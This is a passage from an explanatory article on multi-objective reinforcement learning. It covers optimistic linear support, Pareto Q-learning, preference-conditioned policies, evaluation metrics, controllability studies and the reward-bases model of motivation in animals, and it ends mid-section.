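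If only daily doses count, the best plan is to leave the most skilled worker on the most toxic job. That worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, which is under the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The agent trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept their monthly totals near 400, but their doses sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. The agent trained under SER protected the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled one with much of the most toxic job.

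Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the three utilities together and trained an agent on the product. It put the least skilled worker on the worst job even more often. They take this as a sign that the firm needs more staff or better protection, because no schedule can keep all three workers safe. The experiment had only three training runs per method, and employers should not adopt the combined policy, but the results do show that the choice of timescale can determine who gets hurt. Mertens and colleagues know of no specialised algorithm that handles all three timescales together.

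## How sets of policies are computed

Weights can take infinitely many values, so a designer can't train a separate policy for each. One option is to try weights at regular intervals. With steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs for two objectives and 66 for three, and many of the runs may find the same policy. Hayes and colleagues divide the alternatives into outer-loop methods, which train one policy at a time, and inner-loop methods, which change the learning algorithm so that a single run produces many policies. The better outer-loop methods pick the next weights based on the results so far. In recent years, many researchers have instead trained one neural network that takes the weights as an input.

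### Choosing the next weights to try

Optimistic linear support is an outer-loop method that builds up a convex coverage set. Suppose the mining company has a richer mixed site worth (7, 7), but the algorithm doesn't know this yet. It proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a policy for each extreme. With all the weight on the first mineral it finds (10, 0), and with all the weight on the second it finds (0, 10).
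2. These two policies tie at equal weights, where both score 5. The algorithm trains a policy with those weights and finds (7, 7), which scores 7.
3. The new policy ties with (10, 0) at w₁ = 0.7 and with (0, 10) at w₁ = 0.3, so the algorithm trains a policy at each of these weights.
4. Neither run finds a policy that scores more than 7. There are no ties left to test, and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm has found all three policies in five runs. If the run at weight 0.7 had found a policy worth (9, 4), which scores 7.5, the algorithm would have added it to the set. It would then have tested the weights 0.8 and 0.6, where that policy ties with its two neighbours.

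The weights at which the best known policy changes are called "corner weights". On a graph of score against w₁, each policy is a straight line, and the best known score at each weight is given by the highest line. The graph of the best known score therefore bends upwards at each corner, and any new line that rises above it is furthest above it at a corner. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this theorem, which Roijers published in 2016, as a reason to train at corner weights.

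The method is "optimistic" because it first tries the corner where the possible gain is largest. If the first three runs found the best policies for their weights, no policy yields more than 10 tonnes of either mineral, or more than 14 tonnes in total. At w₁ = 0.7, the best policy still possible is then (10, 4), which scores 8.2, so a further run can gain at most 1.2. A designer who doesn't care about gains below 1.5 could stop after three runs.

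That bound fails if a training run falls short of the best policy. If the run at equal weights had produced (4, 4), the algorithm would have stopped with two policies and missed (7, 7). Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the method with deep Q-networks, which are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so they used the bound only as a rough guide.

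The method needs few changes to existing algorithms. Mossalam and colleagues' network outputs a value for each objective under each action, rather than a single value per action. To save time, they started each run from the network already trained on the nearest objective weights. Copying everything except the last layer worked better than copying the whole network, which could get stuck in the old behaviour. The method is still in use, for example in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025).

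### Storing several values for each action

An ordinary agent stores one value for each action. With vector rewards, different actions may be best for different weights, so an inner-loop method keeps a set of vectors for each action.

In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) illustrate this with guinea pigs that run through a maze to one of four stashes of food. The stashes' values in hay and carrot are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). An animal whose weight on hay is above 0.6 should go to stash 1, and one whose weight is below 0.4 should go to stash 2. Any other animal should go to stash 3. No animal should go to stash 4, although no other stash Pareto-dominates it.

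Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, works backwards from such outcomes. Suppose the animal first walks down a corridor, where it always finds a scrap of hay worth (0.1, 0), and that γ = 0.9. To value that walk, the algorithm collects the vectors available at the far end and drops any that is not best for some weights. It then discounts the others and adds the immediate reward:

| Stash | Value at the far end | Best for some weights? | Discounted | With the scrap of hay |
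|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | yes | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | yes | (0, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | yes | (0.54, 0.54) | (0.64, 0.54) |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | no | – | – |

Repeating this for every state and action until the sets stop changing gives the agent a best policy for any weights, with no further learning. Barrett and Narayanan prove that the result matches ordinary value iteration for every choice of weights. An observer can also use the sets to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. For example, a guinea pig that always runs to stash 3 must have a weight on hay between 0.4 and 0.6.

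The sets can grow quickly. Suppose the corridor leads at random to one of two rooms, and each room offers three vectors. The agent can make a separate plan for each room, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations to average and compare. If an earlier step leads at random to one of two such corridors, there are up to 81 combinations. Pruning usually removes many of these, but in the worst case every deterministic policy is best for some weights. With ten states and four actions, that is more than a million policies. Pruning also becomes much slower as the number of rewards rises, although Barrett and Narayanan expect it to be manageable for up to about five rewards.

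In their own test, the sets stayed small. An agent had to fetch two resources from a grid while avoiding two squares where an enemy might attack. With three rewards, only six policies were best for at least one choice of non-negative weights. They ranged from fetching one resource by a safe route to collecting both and risking both enemies.

Convex hull value iteration leaves out policies in dents, like the company's original mixed site C. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which drops a vector only if another dominates it. In the maze, it would keep stash 4, which has a value of (0.73, 0.36) from the start of the corridor. An agent aiming for that value has to track what remains of it. After the scrap of hay, the agent subtracts (0.1, 0) and divides by 0.9, which leaves (0.7, 0.4) and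 identifies stash 4.

Pareto Q-learning also learns by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities. Ordinary Q-learning moves one old number part of the way towards a new one, but Pareto Q-learning has a set of old vectors and a set of new ones, and it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. Van Moffaert and Nowé therefore store the average immediate reward separately from the set of future values. The algorithm can learn the whole Pareto front if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

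Pareto sets can grow even when nothing is random. Suppose the mining company chooses between A and B every season and discounts later seasons. Each sequence of choices has a different value, but the discounted total of the two minerals is always the same, so no sequence dominates another. After 10 seasons there are 1,024 undominated sequences, and after 20 there are more than a million. A convex coverage set needs only "always A" and "always B". Pareto Q-learning is therefore most useful for small problems in which the user's preferences are non-linear. Hayes and colleagues note that such methods mostly rely on tables of values, and that there has been only an initial attempt to extend them to deep networks.

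### Neural networks that take the weights as input

A preference-conditioned policy avoids storing a set at all. It is one network whose inputs are the state and the weights, so a user can change its behaviour by changing the weights. During training, the algorithm typically draws new weights at random for each run and rewards the network according to them. Since similar weights often call for similar behaviour, the network can apply what it learns at one setting to others. (Developers of language models use the same idea.)

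In 2019, Abels and others compared a single network of this kind with separate networks for different weights. According to Hayes and colleagues, the single network worked best when preferences changed in real time. It tended to lose what it had learned about weights it had not been trained on recently, so Abels's team trained it on a varied store of past experience.

Runzhe Yang and others introduced envelope Q-learning in the same year. When their network updates its values for one set of weights, it also uses what it has learned for other weights. If a policy learned at w₁ = 0.6 is also best at 0.5, the network can use it there immediately, which speeds up learning.

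Xu and others (2020) developed a prediction-guided method for robot control that keeps a population of policies instead of a single network. In each round, a model uses past training results to predict which combinations of policy and weights will improve the set most, and the algorithm trains those. At the end, it interpolates between similar policies to fill the gaps. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, object that the predictions may be wrong and that the search can get stuck, so they instead calculate a direction of change that improves all objectives at once. Suppose the first objective improves fastest if a policy's two parameters change in the direction (2, 0), and the second if they change in the direction (0, 1). Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the combined direction (0.4, 0.8), which improves both objectives at the same rate. Hu and Luo report better and more stable results than the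 prediction-guided method on seven robot tasks.

Pareto conditioned networks, which Reymond and others introduced in 2022, take the desired outcome as input instead of weights. They learn from the agent's own past runs. If a run ended with (7, 7), the network learns to repeat that run's actions when given (7, 7) as input, so training becomes a classification problem.

### Measuring how good a set is

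Researchers most often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. Each policy is a point on a graph, and that point and a fixed reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. If every outcome beats the reference point on every objective, adding an undominated policy increases the hypervolume.

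But the result depends heavily on the reference point. If that point is (0, 0), the policy (7, 7) covers an area of 49, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) cover no area because the first rectangle has no height and the second has no width.

Expected utility instead asks how well users would do on average if each picked the best policy in the set for their own weights. With all weights equally likely, the two measures compare as follows:

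| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | 21 | 7.5 |
| (7, 7) | 49 | 64 | 7 |
| All three | 49 | 70 | 7.9 |

A company that could keep only one of the first two sets should keep the mixed site if it judges them by hypervolume, but the two specialised sites if it judges them by expected utility. Expected utility is easier to interpret because it is the score an average user would get, but calculating it requires assuming a particular distribution of weights and usually a linear utility function.

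Hypervolume has other problems even with a sensible reference point. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022), which combines optimistic linear support with generalised policy improvement, a way of reusing stored policies, points out that a set of varied but mediocre policies can have a high hypervolume. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, add that a network can score well even if it gets close to the Pareto front only some of the time, so a user who asks it for one policy may get a poor one. They therefore also report the share of the network's outcomes that are undominated.

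Many studies also report sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring outcomes. Lower values are considered better because small gaps give the user a finer choice, but a network that produces almost the same outcome for every set of weights also has small gaps.

### The standard tests

Deep Sea Treasure is the classic benchmark. A submarine searches a grid for ten treasures, and those further away are worth more. One reward is the value of the treasure, and the other is −1 for every step. In the original version, some treasures on the Pareto front are not optimal for any weighted sum of the two rewards. Mossalam and colleagues changed the values so that each treasure was optimal for some weights, which made the task suitable for their method. Results from different versions of the task are therefore not directly comparable.

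MO-Gymnasium is a larger collection of tasks that includes Deep Sea Treasure and simulated robots that trade speed against energy use. Jiang and colleagues complain that such tasks usually have only two or three objectives, and that researchers can't easily change the shape of the Pareto front. Their alternative is a simulated city that divides limited resources among competing demands. Researchers can choose the objectives, and the largest problems have 100 demands.

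### Avoiding sudden jumps

Weighted sums can make the best policy change abruptly, which is also a problem for a preference-conditioned network. In the mining example, the best policy jumps from (7, 7) to (10, 0) when w₁ passes 0.7. At exactly 0.7, both policies and any random mixture of them are optimal, so the network has no single target to learn.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* replaces the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule. This rule takes each objective's shortfall from an ideal point, such as (10, 10) for the mine, multiplies it by that objective's weight, and minimizes the larger product. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a weighted sum selects (10, 0). The Chebyshev rule selects a mixture of (10, 0) and (7, 7) that averages about (8.4, 3.7), where the two weighted shortfalls are equal. The mixture changes gradually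 as the weights change.

The paper proves that the smooth rule gives exactly one best outcome for any positive weights, and that every outcome on the Pareto front is best for some weights. If all the weights stay above a fixed minimum, a small change in them changes the outcome only slightly. These results apply to finite problems with random policies, under the SER criterion. They don't cover neural networks or the case of a mine owner who wants both minerals every season.

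To find the best policy, the algorithm repeatedly turns the rule into a temporary weighted sum. It gives more weight to whichever objective has the larger weighted shortfall, improves the policy for those weights, and then recalculates the weights. A penalty on large policy changes keeps each step small.

A neural version competed with five other methods on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks with discrete actions. Each method trained for 2 million steps with eight random seeds. The new method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, where 1 is best and 6 is worst. A simpler version from the same researchers came second with 3.00, and the other four ranked between 3.75 and 4.25. On expected utility, the new method also came first, but its rank of 3.12 was barely ahead of the next best, 3.38, and the margins of error overlapped. It therefore seems to cover the Pareto front better without clearly serving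 the average user better. (Expected utility with a weighted sum gives little credit for policies between the corners, which are the ones that the method is meant to add.)

The full method was hard to train stably on eight robot tasks with continuous actions, so the researchers used only the simpler version there. The simpler version tied for first on hypervolume among methods that learn directly from experience, and came first on both measures among methods that also learn a model of the environment.

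### Carrying trade-offs over to new tasks

Most preference-conditioned policies learn one task from scratch. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to train a policy that can transfer to new tasks, the way developers adapt a large language model to new uses. The policy learns from D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks.

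The policy is a flow model, similar to those that generate images. It gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of states and actions that suits the user's weights. In training, the algorithm blends a recorded sequence with noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the recording.

The network first learns from a broad set of good and bad recordings. It then trains on the best of them, those on the top two Pareto fronts within the data. Finally, it can adapt to new weights or a new robot from a few examples.

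Yang and colleagues compared the network after two stages against MODULI, the previous best method, in 36 tests. In some tests, the training data left gaps in the range of weights. The new method had a higher hypervolume in 30 of the 36, but the median gain was only about 1%. Sparsity improved by a median of 29%. The main benefit was therefore a more even choice of trade-offs, with little improvement in overall performance.

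Yang and colleagues also tested whether the skills transfer. For each of the six tasks, they trained a network on the other five and then gave it 1,000 training steps on the new one. It consistently did better than both a network that started from scratch and MODULI with the same preparation. As they acknowledge, the network may only have learned how simulated robots move, rather than something general about trade-offs. Comparing it with a network trained on the same five tasks for a single objective could help separate the two explanations.

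Users can also give instructions in words, such as "run economically", but these have added little so far. On a hopping robot with three objectives, removing the text lowered the hypervolume from 3.70 to 3.53 (in units of 10 billion), while removing the numerical weights lowered it to 3.21. The text came from fixed templates based on the weights, so it contained no extra information.

### Learning before the reward is known

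Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further and train for rewards that nobody has specified yet. They build on a method that learns two networks. The backward network, B, gives each state a list of numbers that describes it. The forward network, F, predicts which kinds of states the agent will reach after an action. Given a reward function r, the agent calculates

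z = average of B(s) × r(s) over stored states

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The list z summarises the reward function, and multiplying z by the forecast gives the value of the action. If the user chooses new weights, the agent only has to recalculate z.

On its own, this method did badly on multi-objective tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent spent too much time learning about behaviour that no choice of weights would require. They therefore drew random weights during training and used them to calculate z from small batches of past experience. Because the batches were small, z varied slightly each time, so the agent practised a range of goals close to the relevant ones. They also trained the forward network directly on the observed rewards.

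Chen and colleagues' method was the best or close to the best on all six of their simulated robot tasks, which had up to five objectives. Each method trained for 3 million steps, with five random seeds. They then restricted training to a few weightings, which either put all the weight on one objective or weighted all objectives equally. When tested on other weightings, two leading rivals performed much worse, while the new method performed only slightly worse.

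It could also handle objectives that users added after training. A network trained on a hopping robot with two objectives worked on versions with three and four, which included rewards for jump height and vertical speed. This could help in the "review and adjust" scenario, in which a city adds pollution near a school to its list of objectives. This would work only if the agent had already explored the relevant situations, and Chen and colleagues say that exploration remains a weakness where rewards are rare.

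### Does behaviour follow the weights?

A preference-conditioned policy is useful only if increasing a weight has the expected effect. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show that the usual measures can miss a complete failure to respond to the weights. They compared an agent that takes weights as input with ordinary agents that ignore them, on three games: Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. They trained 30 copies of each agent, selected the best, and tested it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

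| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary agent | Hypervolume, agent with weights | Expected utility, ordinary agent | Expected utility, agent with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Team battle | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |

In Snake and the battle game, an agent that users could not steer scored better on both measures. It had trained for a single compromise and became very good at it. In the battle game, it may well be the better choice for most users, but the scores don't show whether an agent responds to its weights. Expected utility can also be too high for an agent that does take weights, because it counts the best outcome in the whole set for each user, even if the agent produced that outcome for somebody else's weights.

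De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the reward the agent earns for it. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher reward, and 0 means no consistent relationship. In Tetris, the correlations were 0.87 for clearing several lines at once, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. In the battle game, the agent responded to the weight on experience points (0.74) but hardly at all to the weight on towers (0.06).

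Snake had the strangest results. The correlation between an objective's weight and how well the agent did on it was 0.96 for avoiding death, but −0.66 for eating the remains of dead snakes, so users who gave that second objective more weight generally got less of it. The researchers suspect the reward was badly designed.

Even an agent that always chooses the best policy can have a correlation below 1. In the mining example, the best policy yields 0, 7 or 10 tonnes of the first mineral and stays the same across wide ranges of weights, so such an agent would have a correlation of about 0.94. With three or more objectives, the reward for one also depends on how the remaining weight is split among the others. But when all the weight is on one objective, the best policy earns as much of that objective's reward as any policy can, so the strongly negative result in Snake is hard to explain without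 some failure in training or in the reward.

When control works, it takes effect quickly. Halfway through a game of Tetris, the researchers moved all the weight from combinations and fast drops to rotation. The agent soon began to rotate pieces much more often, without retraining. The short delay came from the network's memory of the preceding moves.

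## One learned value for each reward, weighted by current need

A preference-conditioned network must be trained on many different weights before it can respond well to new ones. An animal's weights change several times a day as it eats, drinks and rests, and it may face a need it has never had before. Millidge and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement, in which the agent learns a separate value for each type of reward and applies the weights only when it chooses what to do.

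Reward bases were proposed to solve a problem in neuroscience. The standard theory is that dopamine-releasing neurons signal the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and that the striatum, a region deep in the brain, uses this signal to learn values. But temporal-difference learning assumes that an outcome is always worth the same, whereas food is worth much less after a large meal. An animal that learned only in this way would have to eat the food again while full to find out that its value had dropped. Real animals adjust at once. For example, rats that were short of salt for the first time immediately approached a lever they associated with unpleasantly salty water.

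Many researchers attribute such changes to planning, in which the animal uses a learned model of its surroundings to work out the consequences of each action. Planning takes a lot of computation, and researchers usually place it in the cortex. Fruit flies have no cortex, but they also adapt to hunger and thirst. Millidge and colleagues therefore looked for a mechanism that needs no planning, and in a 2022 preprint they described one that is a small extension of temporal-difference learning.

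### The three equations

A reward basis is one type of reward, such as food. Let rᵢ(s) be the amount of type i that the agent gets in state s, and let the motivational drive mᵢ be its current need for that type. The model assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum:

r(s) = m₁r₁(s) + m₂r₂(s) + …

The agent then learns a value for each type, using a separate prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ(s) + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

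Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αδᵢ

This is the ordinary update with one type of reward in place of the total. The drives do not appear in it, so the food value records how much food to expect from a state, whether or not the agent is hungry. Millidge and colleagues call each of these value functions a value basis. When the agent has to choose, it combines them using its drives at that moment:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

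Suppose a rat walks down a corridor to a lever. It expects 4 units of food and 2 of water from the corridor, and 8 of food and 1 of water from the lever. It finds nothing on the way. With γ = 0.9, the two prediction errors are

food: 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2

water: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1

With a step size of 0.5, the corridor's food value rises to 5.6 and its water value falls to 1.45. The rat has learned about both rewards from one walk, and it would have learned the same about water even if it had not been thirsty.

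### Why the sum matches ordinary learning

If the drives stay constant, the combined value is exactly what an ordinary temporal-difference learner would arrive at. The reason is the same as when a designer combines rewards before learning: it makes no difference whether one weights first or adds first. Collecting the terms for each type of reward gives

V(s) = m₁E[r₁(s) + γr₁(s′) + …] + m₂E[r₂(s) + γr₂(s′) + …] + …

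Each expectation is the value of one reward type, so the right-hand side is m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …. Millidge and colleagues use this to leave the weighting until last.

The match also holds at every step of learning. Suppose the rat in the corridor has a drive of 1 for food and 0.2 for water. An ordinary learner with the same expectations would value the corridor at 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 and the lever at 8.2, so its prediction error would be 0.9 × 8.2 − 4.4 = 2.98. The weighted sum of the two separate errors is also 3.2 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 2.98.

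The derivation takes the drives outside the expectation, which is valid only if they stay constant. But a meal makes the next meal less valuable. A hungry agent that uses the model values all future food at its present level of hunger, so it may overvalue a large store of food that it would be too full to finish.

The derivation also assumes that the agent keeps following the same policy. It therefore shows that the agent can immediately revalue its existing behaviour, but not that the new choices are the best available.

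### A preference that flips

Suppose the rat has two levers, with the following learned values:

| Lever | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry: drives (1, 0.2) | Total when thirsty: drives (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 1 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

When the rat is hungry, it values the left lever at 8.2 and the right at 3.2, but when it is thirsty, it values the right at 6.4 and the left at 2.6. Its preference changes without any change to the four stored values, and without the rat having to press either lever again. The rat switches to the right lever when its drive for water exceeds 1.2 times its drive for food.

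An ordinary learner trained while hungry would have stored only the totals, 8.2 for the left lever and 3.2 for the right. After becoming thirsty, it would keep pressing the left lever, which was now worth only 2.6. With a step size of 0.1, and if it always chose the lever with the higher estimate, it would need 22 presses before its estimate for the left lever fell below 3.2. It would then try the right lever and begin to learn that it was now worth 6.4.

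Another solution is to treat hunger and thirst as part of the state, much as a preference-conditioned network takes weights as an input. Millidge and colleagues see three disadvantages. First, the agent has to learn from experience how need affects value, which their model assumes from the start. Second, the number of states grows quickly. A room with 36 squares has 3,600 states if the agent distinguishes ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst. Third, an agent that has never been short of salt has no experience of the states in which salt is valuable. A neural network might estimate this value correctly from similar states, but it might not. But an agent that learns about need from experience can discover effects that don't fit a weighted sum.

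### Where the drives come from

The model takes the drives as given, but Millidge and colleagues suggest setting each one in proportion to the gap between a bodily level and its target. This idea has a mathematical basis in earlier work by van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*. (Bogacz is also one of the researchers behind reward bases.) They let S be the current level of a resource in the body and S* the desired level, and score how desirable the current level is as

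Y(S) = −½(S − S*)²

The score is highest at the target and falls more and more steeply with distance from it. The drive is the gap, m = S* − S. If the animal takes in an amount r, the exact change in the score is mr − ½r². For small amounts, the last term is negligible, so the benefit is roughly mr, the drive times the reward.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water:

| Amount drunk | Exact benefit | Drive × amount |
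|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 |

The approximation is accurate for a sip but badly wrong for 8 units, which would leave the animal as far above its target as it started below it. An animal that recalculates its drive after every sip would still stop in time, because the drive falls from 4 to 0 as it drinks. The error matters more when the animal compares places that offer very different amounts of water.

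If the level is above the target, the drive is negative and the animal avoids the resource. This helps explain how salt can change from unpleasant to attractive. The salt value records only how much salt follows a cue, and the sign of the drive determines whether that is good or bad. An animal that can calculate the gap between the level and the target can therefore want salt the first time it runs short. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body's state, may have this calculation built in. They expect rewards such as money to need more complicated rules, some of which the animal might learn.

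The gap alone is not enough to compare a shortage of water with a shortage of food, because the two need a common scale. Evolution may have set that scale in animals, but a robot's designer still has to choose one, just as when combining rewards before learning.

### Learning more when the need is greater

In the basic model, an animal learns as much about food when it is full as when it is hungry. That is the best arrangement if learning costs nothing, because the knowledge may be useful later. But there is evidence that animals learn less about a reward they don't currently need. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues adopt the scaled prediction error that van Swieten and Bogacz had proposed:

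δ̃ᵢ = mᵢδᵢ

They then derive the update that reduces the square of this error most quickly, which is

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αmᵢδ̃ᵢ

Since δ̃ᵢ already contains the drive, the drive enters the update twice, and the effective step size is αmᵢ². With a drive of 0.2, the agent learns 25 times more slowly than with a drive of 1, and with a drive of 0 it learns nothing. If the ordinary step size α is 0.1, an agent that starts from zero needs about 7 visits to learn half of a water source's value when its drive is 1, but about 173 visits when its drive is 0.2.

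Squaring the drive also helps when an animal has too much salt. Its drive for salt is then negative, but the square is positive, so its estimate still moves toward the true amount. If the drive weren't squared, the estimate would move away from the true amount.

The values end up the same as before, provided the drive is not always zero and learning goes on long enough. Millidge and colleagues point out that the brain may save energy by making fewer changes, and that fast learning is most useful when a need is urgent. But an animal that explores while it isn't thirsty will later know little about where to find water, so part of the basic model's advantage is lost.

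### Neurons that carry mixtures

The simplest way to build the model in a brain is to repeat the same circuit for each reward type. Some dopamine neurons would signal errors about food, others would signal errors about water, and each group would train its own part of the striatum. But a reanalysis of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey suggested that most respond to a mixture of food and drink. Millidge and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which each neuron receives its own random mixture.

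The mixtures can still produce the right total. Suppose there are two dopamine neurons:

| Neuron | Share of food | Share of water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The hungry rat presses the left lever, which gives 8 units of food and 1 of water. Multiplying these amounts by the drives, 1 for food and 0.2 for water, gives 8 and 0.2. Neuron A receives 0.7 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 5.68, and neuron B receives 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.52. Each neuron compares its input with a prediction from the striatum. When learning is complete, the errors are zero, so the predictions equal the inputs. The predictions add up to the correct value of 8.2 because the neurons' shares of each reward type add up to 1.

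The striatum also needs information about the current drives to weight its predictions. Millidge and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons carry this information in their slow background activity and the prediction errors in short bursts. The background activity would strengthen or weaken the response of the connected striatal neurons.

The standard method for training neural networks can calculate how each striatal neuron contributed to an error only if the connections from dopamine neurons to the striatum have the same strengths as those in the other direction. It is hard to see how a brain would match these strengths. In the model, the connections to the striatum are random and fixed, and the connections from the striatum gradually become partly similar to them, which is enough for learning. Wärnberg and Kumar had already used this mechanism, called feedback alignment, in a 2023 model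 of how the same circuit learns movements.

A simulated network with 50 striatal neurons and 10 dopamine neurons learned nearly correct values for five pictures, each of which predicted a different amount of juice or banana. The rewards followed immediately, so the network did not have to learn about later states. The simulation shows that mixed signals can support separate values in a simple case, but it did not test whether they can do so over a long sequence of actions.

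### A compressed successor representation

The reward bases model is closely related to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. This is a table, M, with one entry for each pair of states. The entry M(s, y) is the expected number of future visits to state y starting from s, with later visits discounted. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in that state and adds the results:

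V(s) = sum over all y of M(s, y) × r(y)

If the rewards change, the agent can use the same table to calculate the new values immediately.

Suppose an animal always walks from a den to a field to a river, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, the table is

| From | Den | Field | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Den | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Field | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| River | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the field has 10 units of food, the den's food value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the river has 10 units of water, the den's water value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. In general, if **r**ᵢ is the list of rewards of type i in every state,

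**V**ᵢ = M**r**ᵢ

so each value basis is the successor table multiplied by one type of reward. For the hungry animal, with drives of 1 and 0.2, the den is worth 9 + 0.2 × 8.1 = 10.62. Calculating the total reward in each state first and then using the table gives the same result.

The agent learns the successor table with temporal-difference updates, and the column for the river is the value function for an imaginary reward of 1 at the river and 0 everywhere else. The successor representation is therefore a reward bases model in which every state has its own reward type. Millidge and colleagues describe their model as a compressed successor representation that keeps only the reward types that matter.

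The compression saves a lot of memory. With X states and N reward types, the reward bases model stores X × N numbers, while the successor table stores X × X. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of object, the model stored 108 numbers and the table 1,296, and the two methods performed about equally well. In a room with 10,000 squares, the counts would be 30,000 and 100 million.

In return, the successor representation can deal with changes that the reward bases model cannot. If a predator moves in by the river and makes it worth −10, an agent with the full table can immediately lower the value of the den by 8.1. A reward bases agent that has learned only about food and water would have to learn a value for danger from scratch. If the food moves from the field to the river, the agent with the table only needs to be told the new location, while the reward bases agent has to relearn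 its food values. Both agents have to relearn if the paths between the places change.

The comparison is with the original table of predicted visits to every state, which later methods have also compressed. Successor features, which Barreto and others introduced in 2017, predict a short list of features instead and multiply the predictions by a set of weights. If the features are the reward types, this is essentially the reward bases model. Hayes and colleagues class successor features as a special case of multi-objective learning with linear weights. They see the main difference in where the features and weights come from. An agent with successor features usually receives one combined reward and has to infer its parts from data, which they consider wasteful if the designer built that reward from separate measurements.

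### What has to be fixed in advance

The reward bases model therefore depends on having the right reward types before learning starts. This may not be a serious limit for animals, because their list of bodily needs is fairly short and stable. Millidge and colleagues expect the list to include water, salt, several nutrients, sex, social rewards and the effort an action takes. They add that the brain may be able to learn new types, but the model has no mechanism for this.

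The reward types also have to combine in a weighted sum. An animal that needs protein and carbohydrate together has the same problem as the mine owner with two clients, because no pair of drives expresses its preference. The model allows a reward type to depend on the state in any way, so the designer of a robot with a similar need could add "balanced meal" as a third type. But that works only for combinations the designer thought of in advance, and each one requires another set of values.

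People discount money much more slowly than food or water. To reflect this, the model can give each reward type its own discount factor. An ordinary learner has only one discount factor, so the two methods would then no longer be equivalent, even with constant drives.

### Drives that scale the reward instead

Separate values for separate needs were not a new idea. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, described a robot whose goals take the form of drives. Their framework keeps the drives on comparable scales and lets their priorities change during the robot's life. According to Millidge and colleagues, it also learns a value for each drive, but with this prediction error:

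δᵢ = mᵢrᵢ(s) + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The total value is then the plain sum V₁ + V₂ + …. The only difference is that the drive multiplies the reward during learning instead of the value during choice.

The two designs behave the same while the drives are constant, but differ as soon as the drives change. A rat that learned about the two levers while hungry, with drives of 1 and 0.2, would store 8 for food and 0.2 for water on the left, and 2 and 1.2 on the right. The sums are again 8.2 and 3.2. When the rat became thirsty, the stored numbers would stay the same, so it would keep pressing the left lever until it had learned from new rewards. If its thirst had varied during learning, each water value would also depend on both how much water there was and how thirsty the rat had been when it found it.

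### A separate learner for each need

Other researchers divide the agent into modules, each with its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, argue that an agent with one body has to resolve conflicts between its needs somewhere between reward and action. They propose doing this when the agent chooses an action, rather than combining all the needs into one reward as an ordinary agent does. Their agent has four needs and a separate deep Q-network for each. Every network receives the same information about the surroundings and all four bodily levels, but its reward depends only on its own need. Each network rates every action, and the agent adds up the ratings and usually takes the action with the highest total.

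It matters that the modules report ratings and not just their favourite actions. Suppose the rat has a third lever:

| Lever | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Middle | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 8 |

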